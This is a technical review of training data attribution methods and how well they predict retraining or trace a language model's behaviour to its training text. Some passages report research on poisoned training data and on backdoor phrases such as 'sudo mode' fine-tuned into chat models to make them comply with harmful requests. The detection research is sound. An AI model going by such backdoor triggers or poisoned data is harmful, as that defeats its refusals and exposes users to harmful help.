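Leave-one-out results from one seed barely predict those from another, so no single set of scores could predict both. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly, so the LiSSA approximation can't explain their unstable influence scores, although small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. Their task probably exaggerates the disagreement between seeds, because the network was at least 95% accurate and removing one easy image would have had too little effect to show up consistently.

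The stability of TracIn and the gradient cosine is not evidence that they are accurate. A method that always favours images resembling the query would be stable whatever the network had learned. When K and Søgaard used the scores to find poisoned training examples, the gradient cosine was among the worst methods. They recommend averaging scores over several states of the model, and TracIn with averaged scores was the best at finding the poisoned examples.

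Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, argue that an average effect must be considered together with its spread. They compared 50 versions of a network trained with a given image to 50 trained without it, taking five late checkpoints from each of ten runs for each set. They tested whether the image's average effect on a test image was distinguishable from zero. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

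With different starting parameters, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.331 on 150 images of three digits and 0.692 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Fixing the starting parameters and varying only the batches lowered the average on the digits to 0.025 for a two-layer network. Adding a third layer raised it to 0.370. It was 0.786 for a vision transformer, even though that model had about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

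Nguyen and colleagues found pairs of training and test images whose effect stood out from the noise. These pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments, and the researchers advise trusting attribution only for such pairs. This is sensible, but finding the pairs takes many training runs, which influence functions are supposed to avoid.

Averaging over seeds also did not make the estimates predict the effects of retraining. In the digit experiment reported in detail, no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. The scores did correlate with the effect of one more training step on the example being scored. This fits the PBRF account, in which influence functions estimate a local change to an existing model.

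### Removing groups of examples

Removing many examples at once makes the effect larger, while the noise from the random seed stays roughly the same. If individual effects are independent and add up, the total effect of a random group of 500 varies about 22 times (roughly √500) as much as the effect of one example. For 500 near-copies of one document, the total could be 500 times as large. But the influence formula assumes a small change.

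In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested whether the estimates stay accurate in logistic regression when many training examples are removed at once. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They wanted to make the approximation fail, so most groups contained examples with something in common, such as a shared feature value or a strong influence on the same test example. The predicted and actual effects still ranked the groups similarly, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small.

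Influence functions can misestimate the effect of removing a group of training examples, mainly because they ignore that removing the group also removes its share of the curvature. With a quadratic loss and a single parameter, if the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, the true change in the parameter is the predicted change divided by $1 - s$. A group with a predicted effect of 1.0 and 10% of the curvature has a true effect of about 1.1. A group with a predicted effect of 0.5 and 80% of the curvature has a true effect of 2.5, so the formula ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

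Koh and colleagues proved that the ratio of true to predicted effects is bounded in special cases, such as removing copies of one example, and that stronger regularisation tightens the bound. They also constructed counterexamples in which no bound holds, so the high correlations they found on their datasets are not guaranteed on others. The formula is likely to understate a group's effect most when the group supplies nearly all the data on some point, as when it contains the only documents that state an obscure fact.

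A more accurate expansion can correct some of this. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the second-order term and rescaled the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant. If the group is a fraction $p$ of the data, the rescaling divides the first-order estimate by $1 - p$. For the model that fits one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the ordinary estimate for removing the 3 and the 10 is −1.25. Since $p$ is one half, the rescaled estimate is −2.5, which is exactly right. The second-order term is zero in this example because every data point has the same curvature, but it matters when the group's curvature differs from the average.

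On MNIST with logistic regression, Basu and colleagues' correction raised the Pearson correlation with retraining by more than 40% for almost every group larger than 36% of the data. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size. But on a network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with retraining. The correction addresses the error that comes from removing many examples, which was evidently not the main source of error in the network.

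Results from the clustering method that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026 support the same conclusion, although they measure agreement with the PBRF rather than with retraining. The measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when the predictions are the wrong size. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images removed, adding up the influence scores and rescaling the total for the lost curvature gave an $R^2$ of 0.965, and adjusting two clusters separately raised it to 0.975. The gain was larger for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, from 0.891 to 0.945.

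### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent comparisons of attribution methods use the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Each prediction starts from the original model's output and adds the estimated effect of removing each example left out of the subset. Researchers usually average the score over many queries.

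The data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a test value of 1 make a small example. The test loss at the original fit is 4.5. The estimated effects of removing the four points, in order, are +2.25, +1.50, +0.75 and −4.50. Three subsets give:

| Data kept | Data removed | Predicted test loss | Actual test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 10 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 10 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| 3, 10 | 1, 2 | 8.25 | 15.125 |

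The two orders agree, so the score is 1, although the last prediction is only about half the actual loss. Suppose another method estimated the effect of removing the 1 as +0.50. Its predictions would be 0.75, 0.50 and 6.50, which reverses the order of the lowest two and reduces the score to 0.5. With three subsets and no ties, the score can take only four values, so real tests need many more subsets.

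Random subsets make the test fair, but they rarely leave out every document in a small, important set. If ten documents state a fact and each model is retrained on a random half of the data, only about one model in a thousand will be trained on none of the ten. A method could therefore score well without being able to identify those documents.

The seed still causes trouble here. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ of the model's output $f$ into two parts:

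$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The average and the variance are taken over seeds, with the training data fixed. A better estimation method can bring its predictions closer to the average, but no method can reduce the variance, because it comes from differences between seeds that the training data do not determine. Researchers can shrink the variance by averaging the retrained models over seeds, which requires more training, or they can fix the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do.

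### Following the training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters. Its main rivals account for how training reached them, which can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose we fit a single parameter to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 by gradient descent on the average loss, starting at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and stopping after two steps. The parameter moves from 0 to 2 and then to 3.

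The data point 1 pulls the parameter up in the first step, when the parameter is at 0, and down in the second, when it is at 2. Giving this point zero weight and repeating the two steps changes the result by +0.047, to 3.047. The influence formula predicts a change of +0.5 because it uses only the gradient at 3, where the point pulls down strongly. Differentiating through both steps gives +0.0625, which is far closer. For the data point 10, the formula is slightly better. Giving that point zero weight changes the result by −1.78, compared with −1.75 from the formula and −1.625 from differentiating through the steps.

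TracIn takes the cheapest route, multiplying the gradient product at each saved checkpoint $\theta_i$ by the learning rate $\eta_i$ and adding up the results:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)^{\top}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i).$$

The minus sign gives helpful examples a negative score. In the two-step run, the pulls of the data point 1 are +0.125 and −0.125. TracIn in effect adds them, which gives zero. The correct calculation halves the first pull before adding the second, because the second step closes half the remaining distance to the minimum and so undoes half of any earlier shift.

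*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) presents SOURCE, which does account for how later steps change earlier shifts. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature $h$, a segment of $K$ steps then multiplies the training gradient by

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta h)^K}{h}$$

where the influence formula would multiply it by $1/h$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the multiplier for a curvature of 1 is almost exactly 1, as in the influence formula. For a curvature of 0.01, the influence formula gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5. In a completely flat direction SOURCE gives 10, since 100 steps at a rate of 0.1 can carry the parameter no further than 10 times the gradient.

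Damping of 0.1 would produce nearly the same multipliers. SOURCE therefore gets an effect like damping from the length of the run and the learning rate, rather than from a setting chosen to make the solver converge. It uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature in each segment. In the paper that introduced it, SOURCE helped most with networks that had not converged or had trained in several stages, which describes most language models.

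*TRAK* (2023) addresses the effect of the random seed rather than the training path. It treats the network as linear, reduces the dimension of each gradient by random projection, and averages the scores over several independently trained models (20 or 100 in one comparison). Averaging suits the usual form of the linear datamodeling score, but training 20 copies of a large language model is not feasible. The paper reports two versions that need less computation, one using models stopped before convergence and the other using several checkpoints from a single run.

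*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses where TRAK's errors arise. The linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projection can add much more error, and if it keeps too few dimensions, TRAK may fail to find the influential examples. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples.

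| Method | How it scores an example | What it needs from training |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence | Gradients and approximate curvature at the final parameters | The final model |
| TracIn | Gradient products added over checkpoints | Several checkpoints |
| TRAK | Projected gradients, averaged over models | Several models, or several checkpoints |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature for each segment of the run | Checkpoints from each segment |
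| MAGIC | Exact derivative through every step | A run that can be repeated exactly |

### Exact differentiation with MAGIC

MAGIC calculates the derivative through the whole training run without the approximations in the other methods. It starts from the query's gradient at the final parameters and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the model's state would have altered the final output, and combines this with how each training example's weight affected that step. Adding these contributions over all steps gives one derivative for each training example.

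Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that the same data always produce the same model. In this setting, which they call single-model attribution, the aim is to predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas the usual test concerns the average over new training runs. The single-model prediction is closer to what someone usually wants to know about a deployed model.

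The MAGIC paper tested its influence estimates by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and comparing the predicted losses with those of retrained models. The baselines were TRAK and the EK-FAC method from Grosse and colleagues. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the baselines. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instruction data, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the baselines did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the baselines' had to be rescaled before plotting.

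These results locate the problem more precisely than the fragility studies could. MAGIC also extrapolates linearly from the original weights, so a first-order estimate can be accurate for removing 1% of a deep network's training data. The large errors of the older methods must come mostly from how they approximate the derivative, or from the difference between what they estimate and what this test measures. Choi and colleagues' results support this. With the same architecture, dataset and share of images removed, they found that summed influence scores ranked the groups accurately when judged against the PBRF. The training set-ups and curvature calculations were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that estimates that match the PBRF well also match retraining well.

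MAGIC's accuracy depends on smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth, and that no method that adds up scores can predict their outcomes well. One can often make a routine smooth, sometimes with only slight changes. Smooth training has to prevent the kind of exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues had found between reweighted runs. MAGIC's scores may therefore not apply to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

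The method also requires a researcher to be able to repeat the training run from the same starting parameters, with the same batches in the same order. An outsider studying a company's model doesn't have those parameters or the batch order, and even the developer may not have kept them. Computing the derivative for one query takes about as much compute as training the model, so explaining 100 answers takes about 100 times as much. EK-FAC also needs a compute-heavy fit, but only once per model.

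In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation when there are many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the derivative of any weighted combination of queries. If many queries depend on similar training data, a few well-chosen combinations contain most of the information about all of them. Their method pairs each backward pass with a forward pass and estimates every query's scores from the combinations measured so far.

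To recover the scores as exactly as possible, the combinations should favour queries with large influence values. They should treat all queries equally if the goal is a good average linear datamodeling score, because that score is a correlation and doesn't depend on how large a query's influence values are. Chen and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing alternatives with the same number of passes, on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. Each pass still takes about as much computation as a training run.

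### Errors in methods that follow the run

Following the training run helps only if the calculation matches how the model was trained. TracIn and several related methods assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is the current gradient times the learning rate. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, which sets each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Leaving out one example changes these averages, so it also changes later steps.

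In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked out the derivative for AdamW and compared it with a version that assumes plain gradient descent. They measured the effect of leaving an example out of one training step and then continuing the run as before. The table shows the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects for some of their settings.

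| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

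Matching the optimiser helped in every setting, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for the small CNN. Larger steps take the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. For batches used in the last few steps, the estimates ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested on the MNIST networks.

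This is a problem for pretraining, where a document may appear hundreds of thousands of steps before the end, but less of one for short fine-tuning runs with low learning rates. The largest model Deng and colleagues tested was Llama 3.2-1B. They also removed each example from only one training step, so an example that appears in several passes through the data isn't fully removed. Their scores are well below the 0.97 that MAGIC reached on a larger language model, but they didn't test MAGIC, and the difference could come from its smoother training or from its removal of large groups instead of single examples.

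### Predicting a distribution of models

One response to the noise is to fix the seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) instead treats influence as the data's effect on the distribution of models that training could produce. An average can hide important differences between documents. Suppose removing one document raises the query's loss by 0.1 in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 in a tenth of the runs and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The average effect is 0.1 in both cases, but only removing the first document reliably raises the loss.

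A simple case shows how influence functions can fit this view without any assumption that the training loss is one convex bowl. Suppose a run settles near a low point where the curvature is $h$ and the training example's gradient is $g$. Schioppa and colleagues' formula for the parameter shift $\delta_t$ then becomes

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,\delta_t - \eta g.$$

When $h$ is positive and the steps are small, $\delta_t$ approaches $-g/h$, the influence formula, from any starting value. Runs with other seeds may settle at other low points, each with its own $g$ and $h$. Averaging influence scores over seeds then estimates the average effect of removing the example, as long as the removal doesn't change which low point a run reaches. The curvature $h$ must also be positive at each low point, and training must run long enough for the earlier shifts to die away. In a flat direction, where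 $h$ is zero, $\delta_t$ grows without limit, so there is no finite value for the influence formula to estimate.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also works with a distribution of models, but uses it to avoid inverting the Hessian. Suppose the probability of each parameter setting is proportional to $\exp\left(-\sum_i w_i L(z_i, \theta)\right)$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, so that settings with a low training loss are the most likely. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to one weight gives

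$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta),\, L(z_i, \theta)\big).$$

The right-hand side contains no Hessian. A researcher can draw many parameter settings from the distribution, record both losses for each, and calculate how the losses vary together. An example is helpful if its loss tends to be low when the query's loss is low.

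For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, this distribution is a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of one quarter. The covariance between the loss on the 10 and the loss on the test value of 1 is about −4.47, which is the predicted change in the test loss if the 10 is removed. The influence formula predicts −4.5, and the true change is −4. The two predictions are close because the training loss is a bowl here. In a network, the covariance also reflects how curvature varies from place to place, which a single Hessian leaves out.

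A correlation estimated from 1,000 independent samples is uncertain by about 0.03, and most examples in a large training set will have far smaller correlations with the query. Successive samples of a neural network's parameters also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The sampler has to stay near the trained parameters for the result to describe the trained model, and the strength of the pull towards them is a setting much like damping. A covariance that is accurate in that region could still poorly predict the result of a retraining run that moves outside it.

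### How far EK-FAC predicts retraining

The available linear datamodeling scores for EK-FAC are low and fairly consistent. Andrew Wang and colleagues measured about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and Quirke and colleagues measured about the same on GPT-2. Existing methods did no better in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. If predicted and actual losses both follow bell curves, a score of 0.25 means that the estimates correctly pick which of two retrained models has the higher loss about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MAGIC's score of 0.96 corresponds to about 91%.

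The tests on a single model are somewhat unfair to EK-FAC, because its failure to predict the particular path of one training run counts as an error. Averaging over seeds should help, as it did for ASTRA. But someone explaining the answers of one large language model has only that model, so the scores without averaging are the relevant ones. Those scores justify treating EK-FAC estimates as weak evidence about which data matter in small networks and fine-tuned language models, but not using them to forecast what a particular removal would do.

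Almost no one could afford to repeat the test for the pretraining of a large language model. Leaving out 1% of the data saves only about 1% of the computation, so retraining on 100 random subsets would take nearly as much computation as 100 full pretraining runs. At $5 million a run, that would cost about $500 million before averaging over seeds. Researchers could use the 100 retrained models to check estimates for any number of queries, but only for one original model and one training set. None of these studies ran such a test, so it is unknown how accurately EK-FAC predicts the effect of retraining without some of the pretraining data in models as large as those Grosse and colleagues examined.

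## Whether the top-ranked examples explain a language model's behaviour

Influence scores that poorly predict the results of retraining could still identify the right kind of training text. Someone whose model gives harmful advice may not need to know how much each training example contributed, as long as the top-ranked examples are the ones that caused the behaviour. Researchers have tested whether the rankings identify those examples by using training data in which they know, or can find out, which examples matter.

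In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets. In one task they mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with fewer than 1% of new harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone, and with about 90% after training on a mixture, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. In another task the data fell into classes, such as five emotions or ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and a working method should rank examples from the query's own class as the most influential. The third task used backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Here the most influential examples should contain the same phrase as the query.

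Li and colleagues compared LiSSA, DataInf and the plain dot product of gradients. DataInf is a faster approximation for models fine-tuned with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Their baseline, RepSim, uses no gradients and ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them resemble its activations on the query. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama 2.

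| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
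| Backdoor, one phrase | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

RepSim also did best on every task with Mistral. The expected answers in the class tasks are only assumptions, because an example of sadness may help a model recognise joy, if only by teaching it the answer format. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest. RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations, and all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic.

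RepSim was much worse at finding all the harmful examples. When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, its top 20 contained about ten of them for Llama 2 and about three for Mistral. Someone cleaning a dataset would care more about this figure than about whether the top-ranked example is harmful.

### Whether Li and colleagues tested good estimates

Li and colleagues blame the failures partly on approximation error. They argue that a fine-tuned language model's Hessian has a low rank, meaning that the loss has curvature in only a few directions. The damped inverse $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is then close to $I/\lambda$, and the curvature correction has almost no effect. This approximation holds in most directions, but the training gradients are concentrated in the others, since the Gauss-Newton Hessian is built from gradients. With damping of 0.1, the correct multiplier in a direction with curvature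 10 is about 0.1, while $I/\lambda$ gives 10. Li and colleagues illustrated the argument with simulated random matrices rather than a Hessian from one of their models.

LiSSA and the dot product gave nearly the same results on most tasks in the table, which suggests that curvature had little effect in their experiments. LiSSA starts from the plain gradient, so heavy damping or too few steps would keep its results close to those of the dot product. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a well-computed influence function would perform.

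They also argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved them by the same distance but raised compliance by 91 percentage points. However, an influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, because it multiplies the movement by the query's gradient. Two movements of equal length can therefore have very different scores, so this result is a more serious objection to ranking examples by distance alone than to ranking them by influence.

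The remaining explanation, uncertain convergence, has better support. Throughout fine-tuning, the gradient-based methods had low and unstable accuracy, while RepSim's accuracy stayed high.

Li and colleagues did not test the best estimators available in 2024. They left out EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues had used a year earlier, and they took the dot product without adjusting for the size of the gradients. Their results are a strong reason to be wary of LiSSA and DataInf on LoRA-tuned models, but they don't settle whether influence functions work on large language models. They also make RepSim a baseline that any better method should have to beat.

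### How large gradients dominate a ranking

In the table, the dot product ranked a harmful example first only 0.1% of the time. Because 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, a random ranking would have done so 8% of the time, and the difference is too large to be chance. For a query about insider trading, for instance, both LiSSA and the dot product ranked an explanation of linear regression first. A likely cause of such rankings is that a few harmless examples had very large gradients.

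When training examples are ranked by the dot product of their gradients with the query's gradient, an example with a large enough gradient can rank near the top for many unrelated queries. This is because the dot product equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (6, 8) and (1, 0). The dot products are 6 and 1, so the first example ranks higher, although the second example's gradient points in the same direction as the query's. Normalising prevents this by dividing each dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives 0.6 and 1 here and reverses the order.

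A more refined version, from *RelatIF*, also takes curvature into account. With $q$ for the query's gradient, $g$ for the training example's and $B$ for the approximate inverse Hessian, the score is

$$-\frac{q^\top B g}{\sqrt{g^\top B g}}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary influence score. The vector $Bg$ is the direction in which the example moves the parameters, and the denominator measures the size of that move, giving more weight to directions of high curvature. The ratio is therefore high for examples that affect the query a lot relative to how much they change the whole model.

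Normalising makes rankings more specific, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example. In the case above, the formula without curvature predicts that removing the first example would affect the query six times as much as removing the second, and the normalised scores don't reflect this difference. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that normalising also favours short texts, because a single mention of a city makes up much of the gradient of a text such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences for factual queries were fragments like this, without a finite verb.

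Long documents have the opposite problem. Their gradient usually averages over every token, so irrelevant sentences can dilute the contribution of a relevant one. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant and distracting text lowers accuracy for this reason, and proposes scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores.

### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

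Facts look like the easiest case for attribution because it seems obvious which text should rank highest. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that completes "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris". Their method, TrackStar, gave the top rank to a web passage beginning "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter born in Paris".

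TrackStar ranked passages from a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, without a word search to narrow them down first. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each training passage and each query, and rescale it using the record of gradient sizes that the optimiser kept during training.
2. Compress each gradient to a much shorter vector.
3. Estimate the curvature by averaging the products of pairs of entries in the compressed gradients. This is done once for the training passages and once for the queries, and the two matrices are then mixed into one, $R$.
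4. Multiply each compressed gradient by $R^{-1/2}$, scale it to length 1, and take dot products.

Including the queries in $R$ shrinks the gradient components that all of them share. If every query has the form "X was born in the city of", this wording contributes a large part of each query's gradient, which would otherwise raise the score of any passage with similar wording. Shrinking that part leaves a gradient that is more specific to the painter and the city.

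Even so, according to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state the fact. Chang and colleagues also trained the model for one further step on a single top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer increased. The table gives the average increase.

| Passages averaged | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | +0.81% | +1.90% |
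| Top 3 | +0.59% | +1.40% |
| Top 5 | +0.50% | +1.18% |
| Top 10 | +0.41% | +0.90% |

TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect of BM25's at every depth, and more effect than sentences that other researchers had labelled as stating the fact. A passage that states a fact clearly can therefore do less to teach it than one that doesn't state it.

The test favours TrackStar, because the dot product of two gradients approximates the effect of a single training step, which BM25 does not estimate. The test also measures how a passage would change the finished model rather than how it changed the model during training. The increases were larger for facts the model got wrong (1.42%) than for those it got right (0.69%), probably because the model had more left to learn. The passage that contributed most to a correct answer may therefore produce only a small increase, because the model has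 already absorbed it.

### Removing a known property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues' removal experiment directly tests whether influence scores identify the text that taught a model something. For each property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they compared a model trained on the full corpus with one trained without the relevant sentences. They used only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

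The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 small and medium architectures on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. The researchers ranked five million training sentences, plus those removed for each fact, by how much more they helped the acceptable sentence than the unacceptable one. They compared three versions of influence: normalised gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. The table shows the best share of top-ten sentences that had the property. The models in the table were trained on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, except in the last row, which used 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

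| Property | Acceptable and unacceptable sentence | Share of the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
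| Facts, openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

The comparison favours BM25 on reflexives, which makes its perfect score there less surprising. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so a search for the difference returns sentences containing the right pronoun, and those are the sentences that count as correct. For facts, the comparison is unfair to BM25. The two sentences differ only in the name of one country, so BM25 ranks any mention of France about as highly as a sentence that mentions both France and Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences against the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially.

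K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar was the best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, which is some evidence that the curvature correction helps in language models.

The results for facts count most against influence functions. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. Ruis and colleagues had similarly found the answer in the top 500 documents for only a minority of their larger model's factual questions. Sindlinger and colleagues count sentences that mention only one entity as errors, but some of these may be real causes. For all but the most common entities, the team had removed sentences that mention either entity in the fact, which may be part of why the second model failed.

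The retraining also casts doubt on whether a fact has an identifiable source. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 right. After retraining without the relevant sentences, the model got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right. It also got some facts right that the full model had got wrong, and overall accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also correctly predict a painter's birthplace from his name and the frequency of "Paris", in which case no sentence stating the fact explains the answer.

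Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, although leave-one-out results depend heavily on the seed. It is also unclear whether the percentages would carry over to larger models, whose top-ranked text seems to be more abstract.

### Whether the unexpected sentences matter

Many of K-FAC's apparent errors on grammar were sentences that looked relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this by removing such sentences from the training data.

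Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran that experiment for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each from different starting parameters. To score a pair of sentences they used the margin $m$, the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one, and took influence on the loss

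$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

This loss gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues ranked the training sentences using EK-FAC and the normalisation from *RelatIF*. They set aside every sentence that directly contained the phenomenon and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters with the same data order, and tested it on sentence pairs they had not used for the ranking.

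Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing a phenomenon's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

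This is the best evidence so far that the top of an influence ranking contains text that affects what a model learns. It also undermines the use of the share of expected sentences to judge a ranking's quality. Sentences that directly contained the phenomenon made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, and never more than 34.1%. These rankings would score poorly on Sindlinger and colleagues' measure, even though the sentences it would count as errors had a large effect on what the model learned.

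For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and left the rest in the corpus, while they chose the most influential indirect examples they could find. The largest losses came on phenomena that the models had barely learned, where accuracy may depend on quirks of the test sentences. Each removal also took out tens of thousands of sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the top ten that a person would read explain the models' behaviour.

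### Scoring against a concept

A single query contains much besides the behaviour someone wants explained. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge. It recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. When they grouped the training examples by theme, the most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking, which have more to do with the incidental remarks than with the violence.

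They proposed measuring influence on a concept instead of on the probability of a particular answer. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. If $a(x, \theta)$ contains the activations on a query $x$, the activation of the concept is $v^\top a(x, \theta)$, and extra weight on a training example $z$ changes it at the rate

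$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x, \hat\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

A positive value here means the example strengthens the concept. For the revenge query, the most influential groups of examples now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came almost entirely from the malicious half of the training data.

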